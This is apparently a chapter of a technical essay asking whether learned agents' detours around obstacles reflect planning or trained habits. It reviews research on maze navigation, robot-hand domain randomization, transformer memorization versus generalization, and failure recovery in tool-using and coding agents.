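An agent's success on new levels can also hide its failures. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, generated 1,100 mazes, trained agents on up to 1,000 and tested them on the remaining 100. The agent had 1,200 steps to reach a goal as many times as it could. Each time it succeeded, it was put back in the same maze with the goal in the same place.

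Under these conditions, an agent that remembers anything useful about the maze should find the goal faster after the first visit. If $\tau_i$ is the step at which the agent reaches the goal for the $i$-th time and it gets there $N$ times in all, the researchers' measure is

$$\frac{\tau_1}{(\tau_N - \tau_1)/(N-1)}.$$

The ratio is the time the agent first took to find the goal, divided by the average time it took on later trips. If the agent first reaches the goal after 300 steps and reaches it nine more times by step 1,200, the later trips average 100 steps and the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means that finding the goal once did not help the agent reach it faster afterward.

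Agents trained and tested in a single maze, with the goal in a new place each episode, generally had ratios above 1, though their routes were longer than necessary. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes had ratios of about 1 in unseen mazes. Their ratios were also about 1 when the researchers tested them on ten of their training mazes, so unfamiliar layouts don't fully explain the result. Average reward improved when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, but not when it increased from 100 to 1,000. Dhiman and colleagues suggest that 100 mazes were enough for the agents to learn an average way of exploring.

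They also put these agents in a simple square maze with two routes to the goal. Over 100 episodes, the agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. They tended to set off in whatever direction they were facing. This result is a little less damning than it looks, because the agents had probably never had a choice of two routes in training, where the mazes came from a depth-first generator that normally makes no loops. The lack of loops doesn't explain the ratios, since remembering the goal would have saved time in any maze.

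The study tested one network design from 2017, so it can't show what later agents do. But its agents reached goals in mazes they had never seen, going around walls on the way, with no sign that they used a map.

### Many levels or many states

An agent can train on many levels and still see only a narrow part of each one, because it mostly visits the states its own policy leads to. A block is likely to push the agent out of those states, so it matters how agents cope when they start from an unusual state in a familiar environment.

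In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested this by having one trained agent take over from another. They trained 160 agents to control four simulated robots: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". For each agent, they recorded 200 runs, kept the 100 with the highest reward and took five states from the middle of each. A different agent then had to continue from each state without falling over. The original agent had continued successfully from these states, so they were manageable.

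Humanoid agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed in 3.9% of ordinary runs but in 81.6% of runs where they took over from other PPO agents. For humanoids trained with another algorithm, SAC, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 38.0%. Ant agents trained with PPO failed in only 3.5% of runs after a takeover, perhaps because the ant's four legs make it hard to fall over.

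Each humanoid agent had settled on one posture for keeping its balance, and this posture differed between agents. Even agents trained with the same algorithm visited almost entirely separate sets of states. For each agent, the others' postures were off-policy states that it had not learned to handle.

Lan and colleagues then changed where training episodes started. They did this only with SAC, the algorithm that had coped best. When some episodes began in states taken from other trained agents, the results for the humanoid depended heavily on how many other agents there were:

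| Training starts for SAC humanoid agents | Failures after taking over from SAC agents |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% |
| States from 1 other agent | 55.7% |
| States from 4 other agents | 24.0% |
| States from 16 other agents | 13.2% |
| The agent's own earlier states | 5.8% |

Borrowing states from a single agent made things worse, possibly because the learner adapted too closely to that agent's way of moving. The best result came from sending the learner back to states from earlier in its own training. Choosing old states where the learner predicted poor results worked much better than picking them at random, which gave a failure rate of 19.7%. For the hopper, however, states from 16 other agents helped more than its own old states.

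The improved humanoid agents still ran in one posture. When they took over in an unfamiliar one, they switched to their own and carried on as usual. This useful skill is a learned way of returning to familiar states, which the agents had practiced in training. Cobbe and colleagues report that earlier work on generated mazes found that measures such as random starts often failed to stop agents from memorizing particular levels. Varied states and varied levels evidently address different weaknesses in training.

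A failed detour in a blocked-path test is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks a goal. The agent may fail only because the barrier left it in an awkward position. Developers who fix this by adding unusual starting states to training make the agent more capable, but they also widen the range of situations it has trained on.

### Maps from a different generator

If held-out levels share their blocks with the training levels, an obvious next step is to change the generator. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, did this for a simulated wheeled robot that steers by laser scanner. They used four generators: one scatters obstacles in open space, another builds mazes and removes some walls to create loops, a third connects random points with irregular passages, and the last assembles layouts such as warehouses and caverns from tiles. They trained one policy on each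 generator and a fifth on all four together, then tested every policy on 1,000 maps per generator. The table shows how often the robot reached the goal.

| Training maps | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Passages | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% |
| Passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| Tiles | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% |
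| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

The policy trained among scattered obstacles almost always succeeded on new maps of that kind. In mazes, it drove straight at the goal and hit a wall in 96.7% of runs. Testing it on more held-out maps from its training generator would not have revealed that it couldn't get around walls.

The policy trained on all four generators did best overall, but it still failed in almost a quarter of mazes, mostly by running out of time. Jestel and colleagues write that it "cannot commit to long detours when the direct path is blocked", even though about a quarter of its training episodes took place in mazes. One reason may be the reward, which fell whenever the robot's straight-line distance to the goal increased. But in a second experiment the reward was based on a route computed by A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, and a policy without long-term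 memory still reached the goal in only 70.3% of mazes. Adding memory raised this to 81.0%. Giving the policy the direction of the A* route raised it to 98.8%, though A* had then worked out the detour and the network only had to follow it.

A real robot behaved similarly. The policy trained on all four generators drove into a dead end, came out and drove into it again. A policy with memory entered it once, looked briefly into another dead end and then went to the goal. So meeting a kind of block many times in training does not guarantee that an agent learns to get around it, and the presence of similar blocks in training is not enough to show that a detour was memorized.

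Some networks do generalize to mazes from another generator. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a network that draws paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Without further training, it found valid paths in all 1,000 mazes from a different generator, which had different wall densities and corridor shapes, and 99.4% of the paths were as short as possible. This is good evidence that the network doesn't rely on stored routes or on habits that suit only one generator. It is weaker evidence that the network can choose between routes, because the new generator was of a type that normally makes mazes with only one. The network also sees the whole maze, so it never has to reroute after running into a wall.

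Success on unfamiliar mazes also does not reveal how a network found the path, and even when the network writes out a search before a correct path, that is not evidence that the search produced the path. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small language models to solve mazes using examples that contained a log of an A* search followed by the resulting path. For some models, they swapped the logs between mazes, so that each log had nothing to do with its maze. These models performed about as well as those trained on correct logs, and better on mazes unlike those in training.

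The choice of levels within a generator also matters. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested agents on 20 hand-designed levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. One baseline failed every attempt on at least 12 of them. Agents trained with PLR and ACCEL, two methods that focus training on levels where the agent can still learn, always solved some levels and never solved others. Two agents can therefore train under the same rules and still have quite different training coverage.

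### Held-out levels and P2

P2 requires that training supplied neither the route itself nor a fixed response to that kind of block. An agent that does as well on new seeds as on old ones cannot be relying on stored layouts, so passing on held-out levels is good evidence that training did not supply the route. The CoinRun results suggest checking the performance gap between old and new seeds in each environment, because the number of training levels needed to close it ranged from a few thousand to more than a hundred thousand.

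A high score on new levels provides hardly any evidence about the fixed response. The two halves of P2 conflict here, because adding levels makes stored routes less plausible but also gives the agent more practice with every block the generator makes. With two million levels instead of 10,000, the earlier count rises from about 3,900 views per pattern to about 780,000. The agents that score best on new levels are often those that have had the most practice with these blocks.

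One easy check is to run a simple rule on the same held-out levels, as Wijmans and colleagues did with their Bug algorithm. If the rule passes about as often as the agent and takes routes of similar length, the agent's success gives no reason to think that it replans.

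## Domain randomization and rehearsed disturbances

Level generators vary where the walls are. Developers who train robots in simulation also vary how the simulated world behaves, such as how slippery a surface is or how quickly a motor responds. This is called *domain randomization*, and it is meant to make a policy work on a real robot, whose exact properties no simulator reproduces. It also complicates the blocked-path test, because someone who greases a robot's fingers to see whether it finds another way to hold an object may be repeating a disturbance that occurred thousands of times in training.

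### How developers vary a simulator

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe a project at the AI company OpenAI that trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. They varied several kinds of property:

- the simulated physics, including gravity, friction, the size and mass of the cube, and the strength and stiffness of the fingers
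- effects that the simulator left out, such as delays and slack in the motors
- errors in the measured positions of the cube and fingertips
- lighting, colours and camera positions, for a separate network that located the cube in camera images
- interference from an untrained network, with new random weights in every episode, that pushed on the cube and altered the hand's movements.

Training the camera network with this variation cut its error in judging the cube's orientation in real images from about 129° to 7.8°, while its error in simulation rose from about 4° to 6.5°.

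In the ordinary form of the method, developers choose a range for each property by hand and keep it fixed. At the start of an episode the simulator draws a value $\lambda_i$ for property $i$, with every value between the limits $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ equally likely. Akkaya and colleagues introduced *automatic domain randomization*, which adjusts the limits during training:

1. Start with a single environment, based on measurements of the real robot, so that every range has zero width.
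2. In about half of the episodes, pick one property at random and set it to its upper or lower limit. Draw the others from their ranges as usual.
3. After 240 results at a limit, average the number of goals the policy reached per episode, out of a possible 50.
4. If the average is 20 or more, move the limit outward by a small step. If it is 10 or less, move it inward.

By the end of training on the Rubik's cube, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

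A property's range widens only after the policy has coped with values at its edge, so the final ranges roughly show which values the policy has practised. They are less informative about combinations of values. Because the simulator draws each property independently, ten particular properties would all fall in the top tenth of their ranges in only about one ordinary episode in ten billion.

To compare training runs, Akkaya and colleagues average the logarithms of the widths over all $d$ properties:

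$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

Raising $e$ to this power gives a typical width, $W = e^{\mathcal{H}}$, in the simulator's internal units.

### One grip for every surface, or two grips and a memory

A policy can succeed across all these conditions with a single behaviour, such as always pressing hard enough to hold the slipperiest cube in the range. Such a policy needs no memory and makes no detour when the surface becomes slippery. A policy with memory can instead infer the current condition from what has happened so far and switch to behaviour that suits that condition. This switch can look like a search for another way to the goal.

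Suppose training has produced two grips, one for high friction and one for low friction, and that the two conditions are equally likely beforehand. The hand starts with the high-friction grip. Each time it turns a face of the cube, the probability of a slip is 0.8 on the slippery surface and 0.2 on the other. After $n$ slips in a row, the odds that the surface is slippery are

$$\frac{P(\text{slippery})}{P(\text{not slippery})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^n = 4^n.$$

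One slip gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. Two slips give 16 to 1, or 0.94. Suppose also that the low-friction grip tends to jam the cube on an ordinary surface, so the best policy changes grip only when the probability passes 0.9. An observer then sees the hand fail twice, rearrange its fingers and succeed. The goal stayed the same while the means changed, as with Romeo and the wall, but both grips and the rule for switching between them came from training.

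The policy could produce the same behaviour with a counter instead of calculating probabilities. A turn without a slip divides the odds by 4, so only the number of slips minus the number of clean turns matters. The counter would trigger the second grip when that difference reaches two.

A planner would also benefit from inferring the friction, so the inference is not evidence against planning. A planner would differ in how it arrives at the new grip. The calculation above allows for only two conditions, neither of which is a broken finger. If a broken finger makes the cube slip twice, the result is still 0.94 for "slippery", and the hand adopts the low-friction grip even if that grip depends on the broken finger. A planner that could detect the fault would work out a grip that didn't use that finger.

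### The Rubik's cube hand

The OpenAI project is the best-known case of a robot that coped with disturbances after this kind of training. An ordinary solver program worked out the moves needed to solve the cube, and the network controlled the fingers to carry out each one, either turning the top face by 90° or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. During training, reward rose as the cube got closer to the state the next move required, with a bonus for completing a move and a penalty for dropping the cube. The team trained the network for several months, changing both it and the simulator along the way, and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The network's memory was a set of numbers that it updated at every step.

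Each policy had ten trials on the real hand. A full trial took 43 moves. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on a move.

| Training | Typical width $W$ | Average moves completed | Trials reaching half of the sequence | Trials reaching all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, two weeks | at most 0.57 | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 0.92 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
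| Automatic ranges, months | 1.60 | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, best policy | 1.61 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |

The cube in these trials had built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the best policy got those angles from cameras instead, it averaged 12.8 moves and never finished the sequence.

The table does not isolate the effect of wider ranges, because the policies with the widest ranges also trained longest and on more computers. The two best policies had almost the same typical width, so width cannot explain much of the difference between them, which may be partly chance. A fairer comparison comes from an easier task, turning a solid block to a given orientation, where a policy with hand-set ranges and one with automatic ranges trained for the same time. The policy with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 in simulation and 2.7 on the real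 hand, while the one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 and 13.3. The real-hand averages are imprecise because each comes from only ten trials, but the difference between them is large, and the policies differed only in their training environments.

Akkaya and colleagues also watched the hand recover from its mistakes. When it turned the wrong face, the best policies usually turned it back, then made the original move. When the whole cube slipped round instead of one face, the hand adjusted its grasp and tried again, and usually succeeded eventually. These recoveries are detours in the sense used in blocked-path tests, but the hand had almost certainly learned them in training. The simulated hand's friction varied, so the cube must have slipped very often, and any movement that brought it back toward its target earned reward.

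### Which disturbances had the hand practised?

The team then disturbed the real hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy completed several turns and flips under each of these conditions. Akkaya and colleagues write that the policy "was clearly not trained on" these disturbances, which is true in the sense that the simulator contained no gloves or giraffes. But a policy responds to a disturbance's effects, and the published list of randomized properties includes several of these effects.

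| Disturbance on the real hand | Closest properties varied in training | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber glove | Friction of the hand and cube, sizes of the hand's parts | Close |
| Pokes | Random forces and twists on every piece of the cube | Close |
| Fingers strapped together | Joint ranges, motor strength, interference with each joint's movement | Partial, since nothing listed ties one finger to another |
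| Blanket | Measurement errors, lighting, colours, camera positions | Weak, since nothing listed covers the cube |

The hand's success with the glove and the pokes therefore gives little reason to accept P2, the premise that training did not supply the alternative. The straps and the blanket are more interesting, but the researchers did not quantify any of these tests. Without a failure rate, we cannot tell how much the straps hurt performance, or whether the hand used its fingers in new ways or managed with its usual movements.

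The simulated tests, whose results are reported numerically, are more informative about whether the policy adapted at all. Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 trials of 50 flips each and changed something after the 10th and 30th flips. With no disturbance, the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds over the first several flips and settled at about 4 seconds. When they erased only the policy's memory, the time per flip jumped and then fell again. It would not have jumped if the policy had behaved the same way everywhere without using its memory.

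Erasing the memory could also slow a policy that used it only to keep track of the cube between noisy measurements. To check what the memory contained, the researchers trained a second, small network to predict properties of the environment from it. At the start of an episode, this network did little better than chance at telling whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, but within seconds it was right more than 80% of the time. It was right about the cube's mass only 50–60% of the time, perhaps because mass matters less for this task. When the network had to pick one of eight size ranges, its remaining uncertainty levelled off at 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely ranges. The policy had therefore collected roughly the kind of information that the two-grip calculation uses, though the second network's success does not prove that the policy acted on it.

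The simulated test closest to a blocked path disabled a random joint partway through a trial. The failure rate jumped and then declined gradually. It never fell quite as low as in trials where the joint was broken from the start, and even in those trials the hand did not perform as well as an intact one. The decline is weaker evidence of adaptation than it seems, because trials in the hardest environments tend to fail first, so later failure rates come from easier ones. The flip times avoid this problem because they include only trials that reached all 50 flips, but failure rates cannot be filtered that way. A frozen joint also resembles some conditions in training, where the range of each joint varied and the random network interfered with some joints more than others.

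### Is limited capacity what prevents memorization?

To explain why the policy learned to adapt, Akkaya and colleagues hypothesized that a network with finite capacity cannot store a special solution for each training environment if the environments are diverse enough, so it has to learn a general way of identifying its environment instead. The cube experiments bear on the prediction that enough diversity produces a general solution, but they do not test the explanation that the network runs out of room for anything else. Researchers have since tested both on tasks simple enough for them to know what a memorizing network and a generalizing network would each do.

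In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict a number $y$ from a list $\mathbf{x}$ of eight numbers. A task is a set of eight weights $\mathbf{w}$, and $y$ is the weighted sum $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ plus random noise. The transformer sees up to 16 examples from a task and must predict $y$ for each new $\mathbf{x}$. Its own weights are frozen during the test, so it has to infer the task from the examples, much as the hand has to infer the friction from slips.

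The researchers drew $M$ tasks at random and trained only on those. To do as well as possible on them, a network should weigh each training task by how well it fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is the grip calculation with $M$ stored conditions instead of two. It does badly on a task unlike any of the stored ones. For new tasks drawn from the original distribution, the best method is *ridge regression*, a standard formula that estimates the weights directly from the examples, without a list of tasks.

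With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing method and failed on new tasks, but with more tasks it moved toward ridge regression. To find where the change happened, Raventós and colleagues increased the number of examples per task. This made the network more like the memorizing method below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like ridge regression above it, even though memorizing would have given lower errors in training. At 32,768 tasks, a standard training run included about 3,900 sequences from each task, so the network had enough opportunities to learn each one individually. It also did as well as ridge regression on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorizing method did poorly.

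Some of these results favour the capacity explanation. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. But widening the larger transformer did not. The researchers also tested whether the network stored the training tasks imprecisely. They compared it with a version of the memorizing method that blurred each task by the best possible amount, and the transformer still did better on new tasks. Blurred recall therefore cannot fully explain the network's behaviour, though a shortage of capacity could still have pushed the network toward a different method.

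*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) tested the explanation more directly. Each of $K$ random items had one of two labels. The network saw 100 labelled items and then a repeat of one of them without its label. It could predict the missing label by memorizing the labels of all $K$ items, or by finding the earlier copy and reading off its label. Only the second method works for items absent from training. The network switched from memorizing to copying at about $K = 10{,}000$.

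When Nguyen and Reddy trained the memorizing part of the network separately, on sets of 500 to 50,000 items, it was on course to memorize each set completely, so it had not run out of capacity. They instead propose a race between memorizing the items and learning to copy. More items take longer to memorize, while the time needed to learn copying depends mainly on the length of the list. If the network learns copying first, few errors remain to drive memorization, which slows drastically.

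Memorization time grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$, and copying time should grow in proportion to the list length $N$, so this account predicts that the threshold grows as $N^{1/0.7}$, or about $N^{1.43}$. Doubling the list would then multiply the threshold by about 2.7. The measured exponent was 1.41. A capacity limit would not obviously produce this relation, so the match is good evidence for the race in this network, though Nguyen and Reddy do not rule out capacity limits in other settings. The account also explains why, near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random initial weights ended up either memorizing or copying, with few in between. Two agents with the same training coverage can therefore respond to a new situation by different methods.

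In a race, memorization might still finish later. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied this in three settings: the regression task, a version of the labelling task, and one in which the network estimates the mix of balls in an urn. They model training as a trade-off between how well a method predicts the training data and how complex it is:

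$$\log\frac{P(\text{memorizing})}{P(\text{generalizing})} = \gamma\,t^{\,1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing method's errors are on the training tasks, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex it is. The researchers estimate each method's complexity by the compressed size of the code and data it needs. A list of 10,000 tasks takes up more space than a short formula, so generalizing has the advantage early in training. As $t$ grows, the first term can exceed the second, and the network gradually shifts toward memorizing. With more tasks, $\Delta C$ rises and the shift takes longer.

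With only three fitted constants, $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and one inside $\Delta C$, the model closely predicts the networks' outputs, accounting on average for 97% of their variation in the regression setting. It also conflicts with the conclusion of Raventós and colleagues that above the threshold more training only strengthens the general method. In the urn setting, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift back toward memorizing even with many tasks, although in their model the drift can take practically forever when the two methods give nearly the same predictions. Wider networks memorized more, which the model captures as a smaller penalty for complexity, so size matters but doesn't set a hard limit. The model's main weakness is its measure of complexity, since a program that compresses well is not necessarily easy for a transformer to learn.

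The evidence thus supports OpenAI's prediction better than its explanation. Diverse training can produce a general method even in a network with room to memorize everything. If so, diversity that was enough for one network may not be enough for a larger one or a longer training run.

### From regression to robots

The regression results establish that an agent with frozen weights can respond correctly to a condition it never trained on, without picking from a list of stored conditions. So a hand trained with randomized friction need not select from a stock of grips. It could have learned a general way to estimate friction and adjust its grip continuously. This would still be a learned response to slipping, and P2 excludes fixed responses as well as stored routes, but it would be more flexible than the two-grip policy.

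The thresholds from the regression task do not carry over to the hand. Raventós and colleagues could count tasks because they trained on a fixed list. The hand's simulator drew new values in every episode, from ranges that kept widening, so environments almost never repeated and there is no count to compare with 16,384. No one has a formula for the best way to turn a Rubik's cube under unknown friction either, so researchers cannot compare the hand's behaviour with an ideal memorizing policy and an ideal general one. A bad grip can also leave the cube in an awkward position and change what the hand observes next, whereas a wrong prediction in the regression task does not affect the examples that follow.

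The comparison is also limited because the new tasks in the regression experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks, like held-out levels from the same generator. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) analysed what happens when the distributions differ, using a simplified transformer whose errors could be calculated exactly. Adding training tasks reduced the errors when the test tasks resembled the training tasks, but sometimes increased them when the match was poor. So training on a wider variety of frictions should help a hand wearing a glove whose friction is close to the trained range, but it may not help a hand whose fingers are strapped together, and could even make that hand perform worse.

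## Standard workarounds in the training of tool-using and coding agents

The developers of a robot simulator can list every property they varied, but the developers of a language model have no comparable list because the model learns largely from public text. That text contains a great deal of advice on what to do when software fails, so agents built on these models start with a stock of workarounds. A *tool-using agent* is a language model connected to programs that carry out its requests, such as a shop's order database. A *coding agent* edits files and runs commands on a computer. Both regularly run into ordinary obstacles, such as a missing package or a service that does not respond, and people have written down standard ways around most of them.

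### A package that will not install

Suppose a coding agent has to run a script that turns a folder of XML files into a spreadsheet. The script needs lxml, a Python package for reading XML, but the installation fails. The agent tries four workarounds, and the last one works. Each step has a simpler explanation than persistent pursuit of a goal, though that is how the sequence looks to someone watching.

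- *Pinning another version.* When Python's installer, pip, cannot find the requested version, its error message often lists the versions it did find. The agent can copy one from the list. Forum answers pair this message with this fix so often that the response needs no idea of what the package is for.
- *Using a mirror*, which is another server with copies of the same packages. Documentation gives the full command, so the agent only has to fill in the package name. This can be a fixed response to any message about a lost connection.
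- *Building from source.* If pip finds no ready-made build for the machine, it normally tries to compile the package itself, so the detour may belong to the installer. If compiling fails because a file is missing, the error message usually names the file, and a forum thread explains how to get it. Several such repairs in a row can look like a plan even if each one responds only to the latest message.
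- *Replacing the library.* This is the most interesting step, because the agent has to change the script and still produce the same spreadsheet. But Python has its own XML module with many of the same functions, and many public programs begin with a few lines that load lxml if they can and the built-in module if they can't. The agent may have seen this replacement thousands of times.

The order in which an agent tries fixes can be more informative. If the installation failed because no release of the package supports the machine's version of Python, a mirror won't help, because it holds the same files. An agent that tries one anyway is probably working through a checklist, just as an agent following the clockwise rule enters the dead end at the junction. Skipping the mirror doesn't prove that an agent plans, because it may have learned more specific fixes for particular error messages.

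A better case is one where the standard workaround removes the block but the task still fails. Suppose the script calls a function introduced in version 5 of the package, and only version 4 will install. A habit of getting installations to succeed would lead the agent to install version 4. An agent that chooses actions by their consequences would reject version 4 before installing it, or change the script to do without the function. It would have to do so before running the script, because a failed run would produce a new error message that could cue another learned response.

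### Recorded runs and the habits they strengthen

Developers also record agents at work and train later models on the recordings. These can include *recovery trajectories*, in which an action fails and a later action repairs or avoids the failure. If developers keep only the runs that ended well, they change how common each workaround is in the training data. The table shows how this could happen, using invented numbers for 400 runs in which an installation failed.

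| First response to the failure | Runs | Ended well | Share before filtering | Share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pin another version | 200 | 120 | 50.0% | 64.9% |
| Repeat the command | 150 | 30 | 37.5% | 16.2% |
| Replace the library | 50 | 35 | 12.5% | 18.9% |

A model that imitates the 185 successful runs will pin another version about two-thirds of the time. If each response keeps its old success rate, the model will get past this failure 55% of the time, up from 46%. It improves without learning what any of the responses leads to. The filter does roughly what reward does in Hull's theory, strengthening whichever habits were followed by success.

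A habit learned from the filtered data could also differ from a plan. Replacing the library worked in 70% of the runs that tried it and pinning worked in 60%, so an agent that knew and compared these rates would replace the library first. The imitator still prefers pinning because more runs tried it.

### Failures added on purpose

Ordinary recordings contain only the failures that happened to occur. To get more, developers can break the tools deliberately, much as domain randomization varies a simulator. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built a training set this way from ToolBench, an existing collection of tool-use tasks:

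1. Insert a fault into a run, such as a timeout or a garbled reply.
2. Cut the run off at the first error.
3. Give the task, the tools and the error to GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, and have it write a continuation that recovers or stops with an explanation.
4. Label the corrective steps, so that training can give them extra weight.

This produced more than 50,000 trajectories, about 80% of them with failures. The faults cover seven classes from an existing classification, including calls to nonexistent tools and truncated outputs.

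GPT-5 also had a dictionary of more than 55 failures, each with a response, which Vuddanti and colleagues compiled from developer forums such as Stack Overflow, GitHub issue threads, software documentation and engineering blogs. The response to a server error, for example, is to retry with increasing waits and give up after three or four attempts. If a resource is missing, the response is to check the address and then try another tool. The public workarounds thus entered training a second time, in a tidier form and with many more examples.

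The finished agent uses the dictionary as well. When a tool fails, it finds the stored failure most similar to the new one and carries out the response listed there:

$$f_{\text{ref}} = \arg\min_{f_i} \, d(f_{\text{obs}}, f_i)$$

Here $f_{\text{obs}}$ is the failure the agent has just observed, $f_i$ is a failure in the dictionary, and $d$ measures how different their error signatures are. These memorized detours are easier to inspect than most, since anyone can read the response in the dictionary before the agent makes it.

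Vuddanti and colleagues tested several models and compared their method with others. The table shows what share of failures two of the models recovered from.

| What the model had | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.75% | 21.83% |
| Training on successful runs only | 32.76% | 49.2% |
| Training on faulty calls paired with corrections | 65.86% | 56.32% |
| PALADIN training, no dictionary during the test | 61.4% | 48.6% |
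| PALADIN training and dictionary | 89.68% | 79.77% |

The dictionary made a large difference. Without it, Gemma still recovered far more often than before training, so the training itself had some effect, but Llama did no better than after training on successful runs alone. In all four models tested, PALADIN without its dictionary recovered less often than the method based on corrected calls. These comparisons are approximate because the description of the test without the dictionary does not make fully clear whether it used the same failures as the main test.

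The untrained Gemma and Llama models recovered from fewer than a quarter of failures, although their pretraining text presumably included plenty of advice about timeouts and server errors. A model therefore will not necessarily use a workaround that appears in public text, just as exposure to many mazes did not guarantee that the wheeled robot would learn to get out of dead ends.

Vuddanti and colleagues also describe a version of their agent trained on injected failures without the repairs that GPT-5 wrote. It tended to retry once and often failed to switch tools or change its plan. They give no figures for this, but one would expect it if the agent learned the simplest response that often works.

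The main weakness of these results is that GPT-5 wrote the repairs for training, simulated the tools during the test and graded the runs against guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. A standard workaround might have succeeded only because GPT-5 simulated it as working, and an unusual one that would have succeeded with real software might have earned nothing. The scores are therefore a poor measure of replanning, although they may still show that the agents learned the standard responses.

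Vuddanti and colleagues report high scores for all four models on a separate test built from failures absent from the dictionary. But eleven of the twelve scores they quote are the same, after rounding, as those from the main test. Separate tests would hardly ever agree so closely, so these scores should not count as independent evidence that the agents can handle new errors.

They also report that the agents kept 95.2% of their recovery performance on tools absent from training. Malformed replies caused little trouble. Most of the remaining failures involved logging in or fetching long results page by page, which work differently between services. A garbled reply looks much the same whichever tool sends it, so whether a familiar error from a new tool counts as a new block depends on whether blocks are classified by tool or by error.

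### Retry, switch or stop

In PALADIN, agents learned from written examples of recovery. Reinforcement learning can produce a workaround without a written example, since it needs only a reward. But random failures make it hard to tell good responses from lucky ones, because repeating a request works if the service recovers and fails if it stays down.

*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fixes in advance what will work in each episode. In some episodes the original tool remains usable, so retrying succeeds. In others one tool stays blocked, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent. In the rest every useful tool is blocked, and the agent should stop and hand the case to a person. Each call to an unblocked tool also has a 40% chance of a random fault, which may be an explicit error, such as a timeout, or a reply with missing or wrong data. This makes the test deliberately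 harsh, since only about one run in 170 would get through ten calls without a fault ($0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$).

The paper first measures how much such faults hurt seven existing models on ten sets of tasks, mostly customer service for shops, airlines and telecom companies. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The one exception came from a set of only 50 tasks and could easily be chance. Even the largest models did worse, though some of the smaller drops could also be chance.

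Chen, Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 937 retail tasks. During training, recovery notes in the model's instructions listed substitute tools and the estimated chance of recovering from each error. They also required the model to retry a failed tool at least once and to hand over the case only after exhausting retries and substitutes. The curriculum began with episodes that needed only retries and added the other two kinds later. The reward depended mainly on completing the task, but three identical calls in a run halved it and four reduced it to zero.

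The instructions included both parts of a standard workaround, trying again and then trying something else, and the reward discouraged too much retrying. Training also needed a constraint that kept the policy close to the original model, because without it the agent collapsed into repeating itself within 30 rounds.

A simple counter could choose correctly between retrying, switching and stopping. The simulator never lets random faults hit the same tool more than twice in a row, so three open errors in a row mean that the tool is blocked. An agent could call a failing tool up to three times, move to the next tool on its list, and hand over the case when the list runs out. Like the robot hand's slip counter, this rule only needs to count failures. It would not be enough to complete every task, because substitute tools can return different information. For example, one retail tool looks up a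 product by name and another by number, so the agent has to adapt its later calls. Planning could matter for this adaptation, but the overall success rate does not measure it separately.

On 402 retail tasks that it had not trained on, and without the notes in its instructions, the model's success rate under failures rose from 20.1% to 26.4%. The gain probably reflects learning specific to failures rather than a general improvement at retail work, because the success rate without failures barely changed, from 64.3% to 64.5%.

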